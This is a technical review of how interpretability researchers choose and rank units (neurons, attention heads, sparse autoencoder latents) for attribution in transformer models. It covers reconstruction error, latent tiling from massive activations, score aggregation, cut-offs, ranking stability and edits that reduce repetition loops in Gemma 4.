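Elhage and colleagues say that a layer has a privileged basis if something about the architecture makes its axes special. A ReLU makes the neuron axes special, because rotating the axes before applying it changes what the network computes. For example, a ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). But if we rotate the axes by 45 degrees beforehand, so that the first axis points along this vector, its coordinates become (1.41, 0). The ReLU leaves these unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0).

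The residual stream has no such step. A later layer reads the stream x by multiplying it by a weight matrix W. If R is a rotation, replacing x with Rx and W with WRᵀ changes nothing, because

(WRᵀ)(Rx) = Wx.

The architecture therefore gives little reason to rank the stream's coordinates one by one. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) notes that normalisation is an exception, because it multiplies each coordinate by a separate factor.

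Training can still produce preferred axes. According to *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026), the residual stream has no preferred axes before training, but afterwards some coordinates differ systematically from the rest. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* cites an explanation that attributes this to Adam, the usual training algorithm, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately and so treats the existing axes differently from rotated ones. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) reports that individual coordinates respond to similar inputs in independently trained models. It suggests, but does not test, that a coordinate's behaviour may come from the few neurons that supply most of its input. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) instead finds preferred axes only outside the residual stream, for example in the feed-forward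 blocks.

Elhage and colleagues stress that features often fail to line up with the axes even in a privileged basis, so an axis may not have a single meaning. The architecture can justify treating neurons as units, but it takes experiments to show whether those neurons are interpretable.

### Neurons, heads, latents and the local interaction basis

Attention heads are natural units because each one computes its own softmax. A head with a high score carried relevant information from one token to another, and its attention weights indicate which tokens supplied it. Rotating a head's value vectors doesn't change its output if the output weights undo the rotation, so researchers usually score the whole head. Whole heads are coarse units, and Bushnaq and colleagues point out that heads, like neurons, do not correspond cleanly to single features.

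Researchers developed sparse autoencoders to address this problem with neurons. Anthropic (2023) described a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Each latent can combine many neurons, which lets latents separate such a mixture into its parts. In Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model, Anthropic later found latents for famous people, countries and type signatures in code. Many responded to the same concept in several languages and in images. Some both responded to abstract behaviours and caused them.

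The local interaction basis, the method that Bushnaq and colleagues tested in 2024, keeps only directions that the next layer uses. It starts at the last layer and works backwards. For each earlier layer, it takes the following steps:

1. Find the principal components of the activations, which are directions at right angles ordered by how much the activations vary along them. Drop those with almost no variance and rescale the others to equal variance.
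2. Compute the gradient of every unit in the next layer with respect to every remaining direction, on every example.
3. Rotate to the singular vectors of this table of gradients, which order the directions by their influence on the next layer. Drop those with no influence and scale the rest by their influence.

Suppose two activations are independent and have equal variance, and the next layer depends only on their sum. Principal component analysis can't distinguish the direction of the sum from the direction of the difference, because the variance is the same in every direction. The gradients are (1, 1), so step 3 keeps the direction of the sum and drops the direction of the difference.

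This worked in small networks. In one layer of five networks trained on modular addition, Bushnaq and colleagues counted about 14 irrelevant directions among the principal components and 3 in the new basis. In an image classifier, the method isolated a direction that separated animals from vehicles. Setting the activation along this direction to its average for the correct group raised accuracy from 47.6% to 54.6%.

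In GPT-2 small, the first four directions tracked a token's position in the text, but a random selection of the others was no more readable than principal components. The researchers judged autoencoder latents to be more readable. This may be because a basis can't have more directions than the layer has dimensions, while an autoencoder can have many times more latents than dimensions.

| Unit | Origin of its axes | What a high score identifies | What the ranking can hide |
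|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | the neuron's own non-linear step | a fixed direction that the neuron added to the stream | a concept spread over many neurons |
| Attention head | a separate softmax for each head | a transfer of information between tokens | which of the head's functions mattered |
| Autoencoder latent | training a second network | a direction that recurs across prompts | whatever the autoencoder fails to rebuild |
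| Local interaction basis | variance and gradients to the next layer | a direction that the next layer uses | features in excess of the layer's dimensions |

### What the autoencoder fails to rebuild

An autoencoder rebuilds a layer's activations x only approximately, as x̂. Let ε = x − x̂ be the error, zⱼ the activation of latent j, dⱼ its direction and c the constant that the autoencoder adds. The first-order effect of the whole layer, relative to zero, is then

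∇M·x = Σ zⱼ·(∇M·dⱼ) + ∇M·c + ∇M·ε.

A ranking of latents covers only the sum. The other two terms are part of the output but belong to no latent.

A small reconstruction error can have a large effect on the output. Suppose an autoencoder rebuilds h = (3, 1) from the first example as (3, 0), using one latent along the first axis. This captures 90% of the squared length of h. But since M = h1 + 2·h2, the latent scores 3 and the error accounts for the other 2, or 40% of the output. The autoencoder's training minimises the size of the error regardless of its effect. A researcher can score the error ε as an extra unit to see how much of the output the latents miss, but its direction changes from prompt to prompt, so it has no fixed meaning.

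Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing the activations of one layer of a language model with the output of a leading autoencoder usually made its predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the compute. Studying latents in several layers at once could make the predictions even worse. In the replies, leogao broadly agreed. Neel Nanda also thought the claim seemed true, but warned that converting a loss into compute is difficult and guessed that autoencoders could still be useful. The estimate applies to the autoencoders of 2024.

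### Important latents that do not recur

A second problem is that two autoencoders trained on the same activations with different random seeds can learn different latents, even at the top of the ranking. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that the important latents did not recur across seeds in most of the ten language models they tested.

Delisle and Tan trained several autoencoders per model on the middle layer's residual stream, using five million tokens of Wikipedia text. These were TopK autoencoders, which kept only the 64 most active latents on each token and did not penalize the size of their activations. To measure a latent's importance, they set it to zero and recorded how much the model's loss rose. They counted a latent as matched if the other autoencoder had a latent whose direction had a cosine of at least 0.7 with its own.

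In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match in another training run, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random. In the five most affected models, the averages were 43.5 to 48 for the most important latents and 19 to 27 for random ones.

The cause is a single dominant direction. Language models produce massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few dimensions at a few tokens. These values attract attention to their tokens regardless of content. As a result, the first principal component accounted for 70 to 99.9% of the variance in the layers tested.

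### How latents tile a direction

An autoencoder could represent the dominant direction with one latent, but it can also use several that point only partly along it. Delisle and Tan call these latents tiles. Suppose the dominant direction is (1, 0, 0) and the activation is (10, 0, 0). One training run might learn the directions

(0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, −0.8, 0).

With an activation of 8.33 each, they add up to exactly (10, 0, 0), because their second coordinates cancel. Another run might learn (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.6, 0, −0.8), which work equally well, as do infinitely many other pairs. The cosine between a tile from the first run and a tile from the second is 0.36, so none match.

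Removing the first tile in the first run leaves (5, −6.67, 0). This halves the dominant signal, but it also changes the layer's second coordinate from 0 to −6.67. If the network uses that coordinate for something else, it now receives false information. Li and Janson call this spoofing. Removing both tiles deletes the signal without adding false information.

Delisle and Tan tested this explanation by removing only the part of each important latent's contribution that was perpendicular to the dominant direction. This left the dominant signal intact, but across nine models the average rise in loss was still 71 to 107% of the rise from removing the whole latent. Most of the apparent importance therefore came from broken cancellation.

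Each model had 38 to 106 tiles, about 1% of its active latents, and at most 2.6% of the tiles had a match in another run. In the most affected models, tiles filled the top of the importance ranking, although importance and reproducibility were weakly positively correlated over all latents. The problem is therefore easy to miss in an average over the whole autoencoder, but it affects the latents that a researcher would study.

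### Gradient scores have the same fault

Tiles can also make scores other than ablation misleading. Suppose the output measure in the example is M = 0.1·x1 + x2, so the activation (10, 0, 0) contributes 1 to it.

| Training run | Score of first tile | Score of second tile | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7.17 | −6.17 | 1 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Both runs satisfy completeness. Since M is linear, integrated gradients gives the same scores as gradient times activation. But in the first run, the two tiles would outrank a latent that really contributes 2. No axiom prevents this, because the axioms apply only after the researcher has chosen the units.

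Delisle and Tan's measurements agree. In GPT-2, 5.5% of the top 50 latents had a match when ranked by ablation, 12.5% when ranked by gradient times activation, and 7% when ranked by integrated gradients. In Qwen-2.5-7B, none of the top 50 had a match under either gradient score, although the integrated gradients calculation did not fully converge for that model.

The share also depends on the reference value. In GPT-2, it stayed at 4% when the researchers replaced each latent's activation with its average or with random draws that included zeros. It rose to 83% when they changed the activation only where the latent was active and drew the new value from its other nonzero activations. This keeps the tile on, which probably preserves much of the cancellation. The same procedure reached only 27.5% in Pythia-1.4B, so it is not a reliable fix.

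### Taking the direction out

Delisle and Tan's remedy is to subtract the dominant component before training. If v is its direction and x the activation after subtracting the average, the autoencoder learns to rebuild

x − (v·x)·v.

The missing component is added back when the language model runs with the autoencoder in place. In the affected models, the share of the top 50 with a match rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%.

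A simpler option for an existing autoencoder is to skip retraining and leave out of the ranking every latent whose squared cosine with v is at least 0.01. This excluded only 0.7 to 3.9% of active latents. The table shows the percentage of latents with a match in another run.

| Model | Variance along v | All latents | Top 50 | Top 50 after training without v | Top 50 after leaving out aligned latents |
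|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 47.8% | 6.0% | 99.5% | 95.0% |
| GPT-2 | 97.0% | 46.6% | 5.5% | 73.0% | 77.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.9% | 66.2% | 39.5% | 94.5% | 90.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.4% | 62.9% | 6.0% | 92.0% | 90.0% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.7% | 62.4% | 4.0% | 95.5% | 96.0% |
| Pythia-160M | 93.4% | 49.0% | 13.0% | 83.0% | 87.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 78.1% | 58.1% | 87.0% | 93.5% | 96.0% |
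| Gemma-2-9B | 70.0% | 58.1% | 92.0% | 94.5% | 92.0% |

The two Gemma models, where the dominant direction carries the least variance, did not have the problem when latents were ranked by ablation. Their gradient rankings were less stable, with 16% to 45.5% of the top 50 matched. The last layer of Pythia-1.4B, where the dominant direction carries only 11% of the variance, was also unaffected, and 96% of its top 50 already had a match.

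A penalty on the size of activations also reduces tiling, because tiles need more total activation than a single latent. In the example, the two tiles need a total of 16.7, while one latent along the dominant direction needs 10. Adding such a penalty to the GPT-2 autoencoder raised the share of the top 50 with a match from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in reconstruction error. The original autoencoder design, which combines a ReLU with this penalty, reached 95 to 100% in all eight models compared. The problem therefore occurs mainly in newer designs that limit the number of active latents but not the size of their activations.

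The dominant direction also inflates explained variance, the usual measure of reconstruction. The Qwen-2.5-7B autoencoder explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside that direction. Only about 0.11% of the total lies outside it, so missing a third of that leaves about 0.04% of the total unexplained. Training without the dominant component reduced the error on the rest by 33.9% in this model and by 0.8 to 4.9% in the others.

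This gap was small in several public autoencoders that normalise activations or otherwise limit outliers, including Llama Scope, which Arora and colleagues compared with neurons. For Gemma Scope 2, the error outside the dominant direction was about twice the reported error.

A latent that recurs is not necessarily useful. Delisle and Tan chose five latents from each top 50 and patched them to switch a verb between "is" and "are". When they left out the aligned latents, the success rate rose from 0% to 9% in GPT-2, 32% in Pythia-1.4B and 4% in Qwen-2.5-7B. The remedy also does not stabilise the autoencoder as a whole, since only 44 to 68% of all latents had a match with or without it.

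### The case for ranking neurons

Neurons are already part of the network, so ranking them requires no second training run and introduces no reconstruction error. Researchers disagree about whether people can understand the neurons that rank highest.

In 2023, it seemed unlikely that most neurons could be interpreted. Cammarata recalls that the median neuron in a small Anthropic model scored 0 out of 14 for readability, and that an OpenAI project counted only about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure. In October 2026, Cammarata audited Qwen3-32B and found the opposite. Roughly 90% of cases had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained.

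Much of the difference depends on what counts as related. Cammarata argues that neurons develop by branching out from an original function. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy" and finally "do it yourself". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would think the neuron detected unrelated things.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested the idea more systematically on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many feed-forward blocks, called experts. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of the active experts' neuron activations on each forward pass raised the loss by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote descriptions of neurons, which another model used to tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Passages on similar subjects would be a harder test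 than random text. The researchers found that most neurons have one dominant function but acknowledge that some are genuinely polysemantic, with several unrelated functions.

Shone and Dunlap, at Anthropic, judged neurons by what they add to the output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both on a prompt about who wrote one of the Gospels and on one about the password cracker John the Ripper. An automatic description of when the neuron fires does not mention John. What a neuron adds is more relevant for attribution, because the score measures the neuron's effect on the output. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which makes it easier to compare neurons from different layers in one ranking.

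Ranking neurons by causal effect may favour those that are easier to interpret. *do we need sparsity afterall*, a 20-hour project on Gemma-2-2B, selected neurons this way and could often interpret their activations by comparing prompts. No such pattern was visible across all neurons. The project is too small to show how general this is.

### The case for learned latents

The main argument for latents is that a single concept may involve many neurons. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda argued that interpretable features usually combine extremely large numbers of neurons, so circuits built from neurons would become intractably large. Arora and colleagues' circuits of about 200 neurons are evidence against this, but only for one grammatical rule. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.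 These neurons generally represent related concepts, so a researcher can still interpret them, but a latent that combined them would take up only one place on a short list.

Larger models also need more neurons. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Tigges and colleagues' figure also leaves out the shared expert, a block that processes every token. With it included, their rule keeps about 18% of the model's active neurons rather than 7.8%. These results measure how many neurons a model needs and provide little evidence about whether each one is readable. inneratom-ai has announced a test of the 90% estimate but had not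 published it by the end of November 2026.

Cammarata's essay also reports that autoencoders mostly found copies of existing neurons, according to a summary by Africa (2026) in *David Africa's Shortform*. If that holds generally, ranking latents would be much like ranking neurons, but with added reconstruction error. The evidence so far comes from models with public weights. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) notes that nobody outside the leading labs knows whether the techniques apply to those labs' undisclosed architectures, but expects at least some to transfer.

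The better choice of units also depends on how they will be used. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, but usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For explaining an output, neurons are the better first choice within feed-forward blocks, because every score then belongs to a real part of the network. The residual stream has no neurons, so latents remain useful there, as long as the researcher first checks how much of the variance lies along one direction.

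## From scores on single examples to a short list

A scoring method gives every unit a separate score at each token of each prompt. To turn these into a short list, a researcher has to combine them into one number per unit and decide how many units to keep. These two choices can change the list even when the scores are exact.

### Combining the scores

Suppose unit A scores +2 on one prompt and −2 on another, while unit B scores 0.5 on both. The table shows four ways to combine each unit's two scores. In the last row, the scores come from two contrasting completions of the same prompt instead of two prompts.

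| Combination | A | B | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed average | 0 | 0.5 | How much does the unit raise the output measure on average? |
| Average size | 2 | 0.5 | How far does the unit usually move the measure, in either direction? |
| Root mean square | 2 | 0.5 | How far does it move the measure, with extra weight on rare, large effects? |
| Difference between completions | 4 | 0 | How much more does the unit favour one completion than the other? |

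The signed average ranks B first because A's effects cancel out. That ranking suits someone who plans to remove a unit permanently and cares only about the average result. It is misleading for finding the units the model relies on, because A has four times as much effect as B on each prompt.

Cancellation can also mean that the output measure doesn't suit the task. Suppose A represents whether a claim is true, and the measure is the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no". A scores +2 on a true claim and −2 on a false one, although it helped the model both times. If the measure is instead the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the wrong one, A scores +2 on both claims and ranks first by signed average.

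Average size and root mean square agree on A and B but can disagree on units that matter on only a few prompts. A unit that scores 4 on one prompt and 0 on three others has an average size of 1 and a root mean square of 2. A unit that scores 1.5 on all four prompts has 1.5 on both measures, so it ranks above the first unit by average size and below it by root mean square.

Noise also raises a unit's score under both methods. Suppose a unit has no effect, but its score on each prompt is off by 0.5 in a random direction. Its root mean square is 0.5, the same as B's, however many prompts the researcher adds. Its signed average shrinks towards zero, to roughly 0.05 after 100 prompts.

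In *Perturbation Probing*, Liu, Li and Wu (2026) score a feed-forward neuron on each example by multiplying the change in its activation when they alter the prompt by how strongly its output direction favours one group of answer words over another. They then take the root mean square of these scores across examples. This discards the sign, so they use the neuron's output weights to determine the direction of its effect.

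It usually makes sense to sum a neuron's signed scores over all tokens in a prompt before taking absolute values or squares. This sum is the first-order effect of ablating the neuron everywhere in the prompt, so a neuron that scores +1 at one token and −1 at another has roughly no effect on the output. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) sums scores this way.

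To compare two one-word answers, a researcher can use the difference between their logits as the output measure. *Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) does this with a false answer stated in the prompt and the true answer that the model remembers. For longer completions, a researcher can compute a unit's attribution score for the log-probability of each completion, which is a sum over its tokens, and subtract one score from the other. Suppose a unit for medical vocabulary scores 3.0 on bad advice and 2.9 on good advice, while another unit scores 0.8 and −0.2. The differences are 0.1 and 1.0, so the second unit ranks first.

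Subtracting one completion's scores from another's removes units that both completions need, as a contrasting prompt does. The result also depends on the completions' lengths. A unit that adds 0.1 at every token scores 2 on a completion of 20 tokens but 1 on a completion of 10, so researchers should match the lengths or divide each score by the number of tokens. No way of combining scores suits every purpose, because each discards information that some researchers may need, such as the sign of an effect or how often it occurs.

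### An average with a penalty for uncertainty

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RACE*, start from the signed average but subtract a penalty for uncertainty. Their score is approximately

mean − 1.64 × standard deviation / √n,

where n is the number of tokens observed. They want to exclude neurons whose contributions are large on average but unsteady. With many tokens, however, the penalty almost disappears. Their programming problems supplied 98,560 tokens, which makes the penalty about 0.5% of the standard deviation, so the ranking must be close to that of the plain average. The formula also treats tokens as independent, although tokens from the same answer are not, and so probably understates the uncertainty.

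RACE averages a score that measures how far a neuron's contribution extends in the direction of its block's whole output, not how much the neuron affects the answer. If two neurons add (3, 0) and (0, 1), the block's output is (3, 1), with a length of 3.16. Projecting each contribution onto that direction gives scores of 2.85 and 0.32, which add up to the length, apart from rounding. If the model's answer depends only on the second coordinate, the second neuron supplies the entire effect but gets a tenth of the total score. The method's advantage is speed, because it needs no backward pass.

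### Choosing a cut-off

The simplest cut-off keeps a fixed number of units, either in each layer or overall. If the best neuron in layer 1 scores 0.01 and the tenth-best in layer 20 scores 0.5, keeping five neurons per layer includes the layer 1 neuron and leaves out the layer 20 one. This makes sense only if scores from different layers are not comparable. That is the case with RACE, whose highest scores are concentrated in late layers for every task tested, so Wang and colleagues rank neurons within each layer.

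Attribution scores are all in units of the output measure, so it is more natural to rank all layers in a single list, but that list can come mostly from a few layers. The 50 neurons that Liu and colleagues selected for one behaviour of Qwen3-4B all came from the last seven of its 36 layers. Their score counts only what a neuron adds directly to the final output, which probably favours late layers.

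A threshold, such as Arora and colleagues' cut-off of 0.5% of the output measure, lets the number of units vary with the prompt. Statistical significance is a poor threshold because even tiny effects can be reliably different from zero. With only ten prompts, Wang and colleagues found that 82% of neurons had a positive score after the uncertainty penalty, and 62% still did at a much stricter confidence level.

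The other option is to remove larger and larger sets and look for the size at which the effect levels off. Liu and colleagues tried 15 sizes from 1 to 300 neurons and measured the gap between the logits of two groups of opening words. On the 16 prompts used for the ranking, the effect levelled off at about 37 neurons, and they kept 50. On 200 new prompts, removing 50 neurons reduced the gap by 57% and removing 200 reduced it by 71%, so the effect was still growing past 50.

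Some curves have no natural cutoff because they level off only when accuracy is near zero. Wang and colleagues removed the top feed-forward neurons for programming from each layer of Qwen3-4B. Accuracy on a separate set of programming problems fell from 84% to 83% after removing the top 0.1%, to 40% after 0.5% and to 1% after 1%.

There may also be no right cut-off, because a ranking always has a top 50, even if none of its members matter. Liu and colleagues ranked neurons for eight behaviours of Qwen3-4B. For six of them, including recalling facts and detecting arithmetic, removing the top 50 neurons had no effect on the measure.

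### Units that score high on almost every input

Some units rank near the top for almost any text. Wang and colleagues compared the top 1% of neurons for mathematics, programming and encyclopedia articles. They divided the number of units in all three lists by the number in at least one, then averaged this overlap over layers. The average overlap was 0.26 for the output channels of attention layers and 0.09 for feed-forward neurons.

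To exclude such units, they also rank neurons on general text and skip those that score high there. Without this filter, removing five feed-forward neurons per layer raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 264% on programming problems and 741% on encyclopedia articles. With the filter, removing 1% of the neurons, about 97 per layer, raised perplexity by 77% on the programming problems and 3% on the articles. Using web pages instead of encyclopedia articles as the general text changed accuracy by at most three percentage points on any of the six benchmarks.

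The filter is useful for changing one ability while leaving the others alone. It is less useful for explaining a particular answer, because a unit that the model needs for all text is also necessary for that answer.

With the filter, RACE's neurons were more specific to programming than those chosen by gradient times activation. Removing RACE's neurons lowered accuracy on a mathematics competition from 87% to 75%, while removing the gradient method's neurons lowered it to 46%. However, the comparison is weak evidence against gradients because Wang and colleagues replaced negative gradient scores with zero before averaging, which favours units with fluctuating scores. Under that rule, unit A from the first example gets 1 and B gets 0.5.

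### Switching off low-scoring neurons

If scores identify the units that matter, a model should work without the rest. Song, Yin and colleagues tested this in *Attribution-Based Sparse Activation in Large Language Models* by switching off the lowest-scoring neurons and attention heads. The table shows how closely the models' answers matched reference answers (the BLEU score, out of 100) when half of the units stayed on.

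| Model | All units on | Gradient × activation, signed | The same, absolute value | Activation size | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 33.9 | 22.5 | 23.7 | 25.3 | 29.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 26.5 | 4.2 | 10.1 | 13.6 | 24.5 |
| Gemma-2B | 10.7 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 7.0 | 8.0 |
| MobiLlama-0.5B | 5.5 | 1.1 | 2.6 | 2.9 | 4.6 |

Activation size did better than either plain gradient score in all four models, although it is a poor guide to the most important neurons. This is probably because the gradient describes small changes to one unit, while switching off half of the network is a large change to many. Signed scores also put units with strong negative effects at the bottom of the list, so these are switched off first. This helped when only 10% of units were switched off, and signed scores beat absolute values in three of the four models.

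Song and colleagues point out that switching off some neurons changes the scores of others. Their corrected score adds a term for this:

gradient × activation + ½ × |activation| × length of the layer's gradient.

The gradient's length is the same for every neuron in a layer, so within a layer the correction is proportional to activation size. If the gradient were spread evenly across the 10,240 neurons in each Phi-2 layer, the correction would be about 50 times as large as a neuron's own score. So it is surprising that the corrected score did so much better than activation size alone.

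The correction worked best when the researchers switched off the same share of units in every layer, rather than all units below a common threshold. They report that models can have 60 to 70% of their units switched off with less than a 5% loss of accuracy, where the 5% means BLEU points. With 60% of its units off, Llama-3-8B lost 4.9 points, or 18% of its original score.

### How much the list depends on the examples

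Retraining an autoencoder can change which latents exist, but a list can also change when the units stay the same. Wang and colleagues measured how quickly RACE's selection stabilizes as they add programming problems. They compared the top 1% from each smaller set with the top 1% from all 378 problems.

| Problems used | Overlap, feed-forward | Overlap, attention |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
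| 50 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| 200 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| 300 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

Overlap is again the number of shared units divided by the number that appear in at least one list. A value of 0.58 means that two lists of equal length share about 73% of their members, and 0.82 means about 90%. These figures somewhat overstate the agreement because the smaller sets are part of the full one, so the overlap must reach 1 when the smaller set grows to the full set. Lists from two separate sets of 100 problems would probably overlap less. The results also concern how stable a neuron's contribution to its own block is, and may not apply to attribution scores.

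The number of tokens matters as well as the number of prompts. When Wang and colleagues selected neurons using all the generated tokens of each answer, removing those neurons lowered accuracy on the separate programming problems from 84% to 1%. When they used only the first generated token, accuracy fell only to 77%.

Liu and colleagues found even higher agreement between prompts. They split their prompts randomly into two halves and made a list of 50 neurons from each, and the two lists shared 47 neurons. Part of each score comes from the model's weights and is the same for every prompt, which makes high agreement easier to reach.

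Their lists changed more when they altered the prompts in a different way. For sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's false claims, the lists of 50 neurons from three kinds of alteration had 30 to 35 in common. Two random lists of 50 from the model's 350,208 neurons would share almost none, so chance doesn't explain the overlap, but about a third of each list depended on the alteration. The choice of words in the output measure could matter more. When they replaced the word that stood for a refusal, the old and new lists overlapped by only 30%.

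Rankings of attention heads can be stable even between models. Pandere and colleagues compared three base models with their instruction-tuned versions on prompts that contradict a known fact, such as a claim that Lionel Messi plays basketball. In each pair, eight or nine of the top ten heads were the same. Suppressing the top five heads that favour the prompt's claim made the base models follow it much less often, while suppressing random heads from late layers had almost no effect. The rankings are probably stable partly because they average over at least 764 prompts and cover far fewer units than a ranking of neurons.

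### Repetition loops in Gemma 4

A study of Google's Gemma 4 models shows that even very unstable rankings can yield useful results. When asked for long factual lists, these models sometimes repeat themselves until they run out of space. Asked for the 88 constellations, the smallest model gave mostly correct names up to number 47 and then wrote "Volans" 41 times. Lazaridis and colleagues tried to stop the repetition with small permanent changes to the weights.

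They first recorded a run that ended in a loop, then zeroed one layer's attention or feed-forward block at a time to see which layers affected the probability of the repeated word. They scored every neuron in a candidate layer by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the repeated word's log-probability with respect to that activation. They then tried many edits to high-ranking neurons and kept the edits that reduced loops in complete answers without harming performance on standard benchmarks. These trials used eight prompts with eight random seeds each, both with and without the model's "thinking" mode, in which it reasons before answering.

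The rankings differed greatly from one loop to the next. The researchers compared six looping runs in each of two models, E4B and 31B.

| Comparison | Rank correlation, E4B | Top-100 overlap, E4B | Rank correlation, 31B | Top-100 overlap, 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same prompt | 0.056 | 0.097 | 0.122 | 0.205 |
| Different prompts | 0.007 | 0.081 | 0.138 | 0.198 |

The rank correlations partly reflect the thousands of neurons with scores near zero, whose order is mostly noise. The overlap of the top 100 is low, though at least several times what chance would give. Different loops also repeat different words, so the output measure changes from run to run. The layer with the strongest effect did not match the layer the researchers edited in any of the six runs, for either model.

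The ranking for the 31B model combines rankings from two prompts that asked for the episodes of the television series *Firefly* and *The Wire*. The table gives the best result for each method on the trial prompts in thinking mode.

| Neurons removed | Number | Runs with loops, out of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 13 |
| Near the top of both rankings | 10–33 | 9–11 |
| In the top 200 of either ranking | 367 | 6 |
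| Top 1,000 for *The Wire* | 1,000 | 4 |
| Highest sum of the two scores | 1,000 | 1 |
| Higher of the two scores | 1,000 | 1 |
| Top 1,000 for *Firefly* and top 100 for *The Wire* | 1,062 | 0 |

Neurons that ranked high on both prompts were not enough. Lazaridis and colleagues suggest that each prompt leads to its own kind of loop, so keeping only the shared neurons discards the ones that sustain each loop. But the shared lists were also 30 to 100 times shorter than the 1,000-neuron lists, which could explain much of the difference.

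The final edits removed three neurons in E4B and 1,062 in 31B. In E2B, the smallest model, they reversed the sign of one neuron's output and amplified another's. In the 26B model, a mixture of experts, they disabled three of 3,840 experts. These three were chosen because the model used them much more often during a loop than before it, not because of their attribution scores.

A score at one word can miss an important unit, such as the E2B neuron with the reversed sign. Zeroing this neuron at the start of the loop changed the probability of the repeated word by less than 0.0001. Its small effects seem to build up over hundreds of tokens. The researchers found the right layer only by trying edits in layers 8 to 20.

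They then kept the edits unchanged and tested them on six new prompts with new random seeds. The number of runs with loops fell from 46 to 12 out of 384. For comparison, they made five random edits per model, each applying the same kind of change to the same number of units in the same layers. Each row below covers 48 runs.

| Model | Thinking mode | Loops before | After selected edit | After random edits |
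|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | on | 0 | 1 | 0–2 |
| E2B | off | 6 | 0 | 3–5 |
| E4B | on | 9 | 2 | 4–8 |
| E4B | off | 9 | 0 | 7–10 |
| 26B | on | 5 | 2 | 1–4 |
| 26B | off | 4 | 4 | 2–5 |
| 31B | on | 13 | 3 | 5–11 |
| 31B | off | 0 | 0 | 0–1 |

The selected edit reduced loops more than every random edit for E4B in both modes, for E2B without thinking, and for 31B with thinking. It was not distinguishable from the random edits for the 26B model, or for E2B with thinking. Without thinking, 31B had no loops to remove. Random edits also reduced loops in several cases, so part of the overall reduction probably comes from disturbing the model in any way.

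The benefit may not extend far beyond these prompts. All the loops occurred on four prompts that reworded ones used to choose the edits. When the researchers allowed for differences between prompts, the estimated reduction over all models was 8.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.8 to 18.0. Each model's individual interval included zero. E2B also finished fewer answers and left more items off its lists after the edit. An edit to a single E2B neuron had removed all 13 loops on the trial prompts, but on the new prompts it reduced them only from 6 to 4.

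Results were similar in two other model families. The rank correlations between loops were 0.024 in Qwen3.5-4B and 0.004 in LFM2.5-1.2B, but editing 100 neurons in the Qwen model reduced the number of answers with loops from 74 to 42 out of 400.

The random controls don't show how much the rankings contributed. The selected edits were the best of many that the researchers had tried on complete answers, whereas they drew the random edits only once. Where the selected edit did better, those particular neurons mattered, but an equally long search among random neurons might also have found a good edit. Running that search would show how much time the attribution scores save.

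## Testing the selected units together

A ranking scores units one at a time, but researchers usually draw conclusions about the whole short list, for example that its units together produce a behaviour or that removing them would stop it. These conclusions require testing the units together, because several units can contribute to the same function, compensate for one another when some are removed, or have an effect only in combination.

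### From single effects to the effect of a set

Let E be the fall in the output measure after removing one or more units. For two units a and b,

E(a and b) = E(a) + E(b) + I(a, b),

where I, the interaction, is the part of the joint effect that the single effects leave out. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove the general version, which has one interaction for every subset of two or more units. A list of 50 units has 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples, and a ranking by single effects leaves out all their interactions.

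Consider a network with four units and the output measure

y = h1·h2 + min(1, h3 + h4).

All activations are 1 and the reference is zero, so y = 2. Units h1 and h2 form an AND gate, and h3 and h4 form an OR gate.

| Units removed | Single effects | Joint effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 and h2 | 1 and 1 | 1 | −1 |
| h3 and h4 | 0 and 0 | 1 | +1 |
| h1 and h3 | 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 |

Each gate contributes 1 to the output. But removing units one at a time gives the AND gate a total score of 2 and the OR gate a score of 0, the same score the redundant pair in the toy network received.

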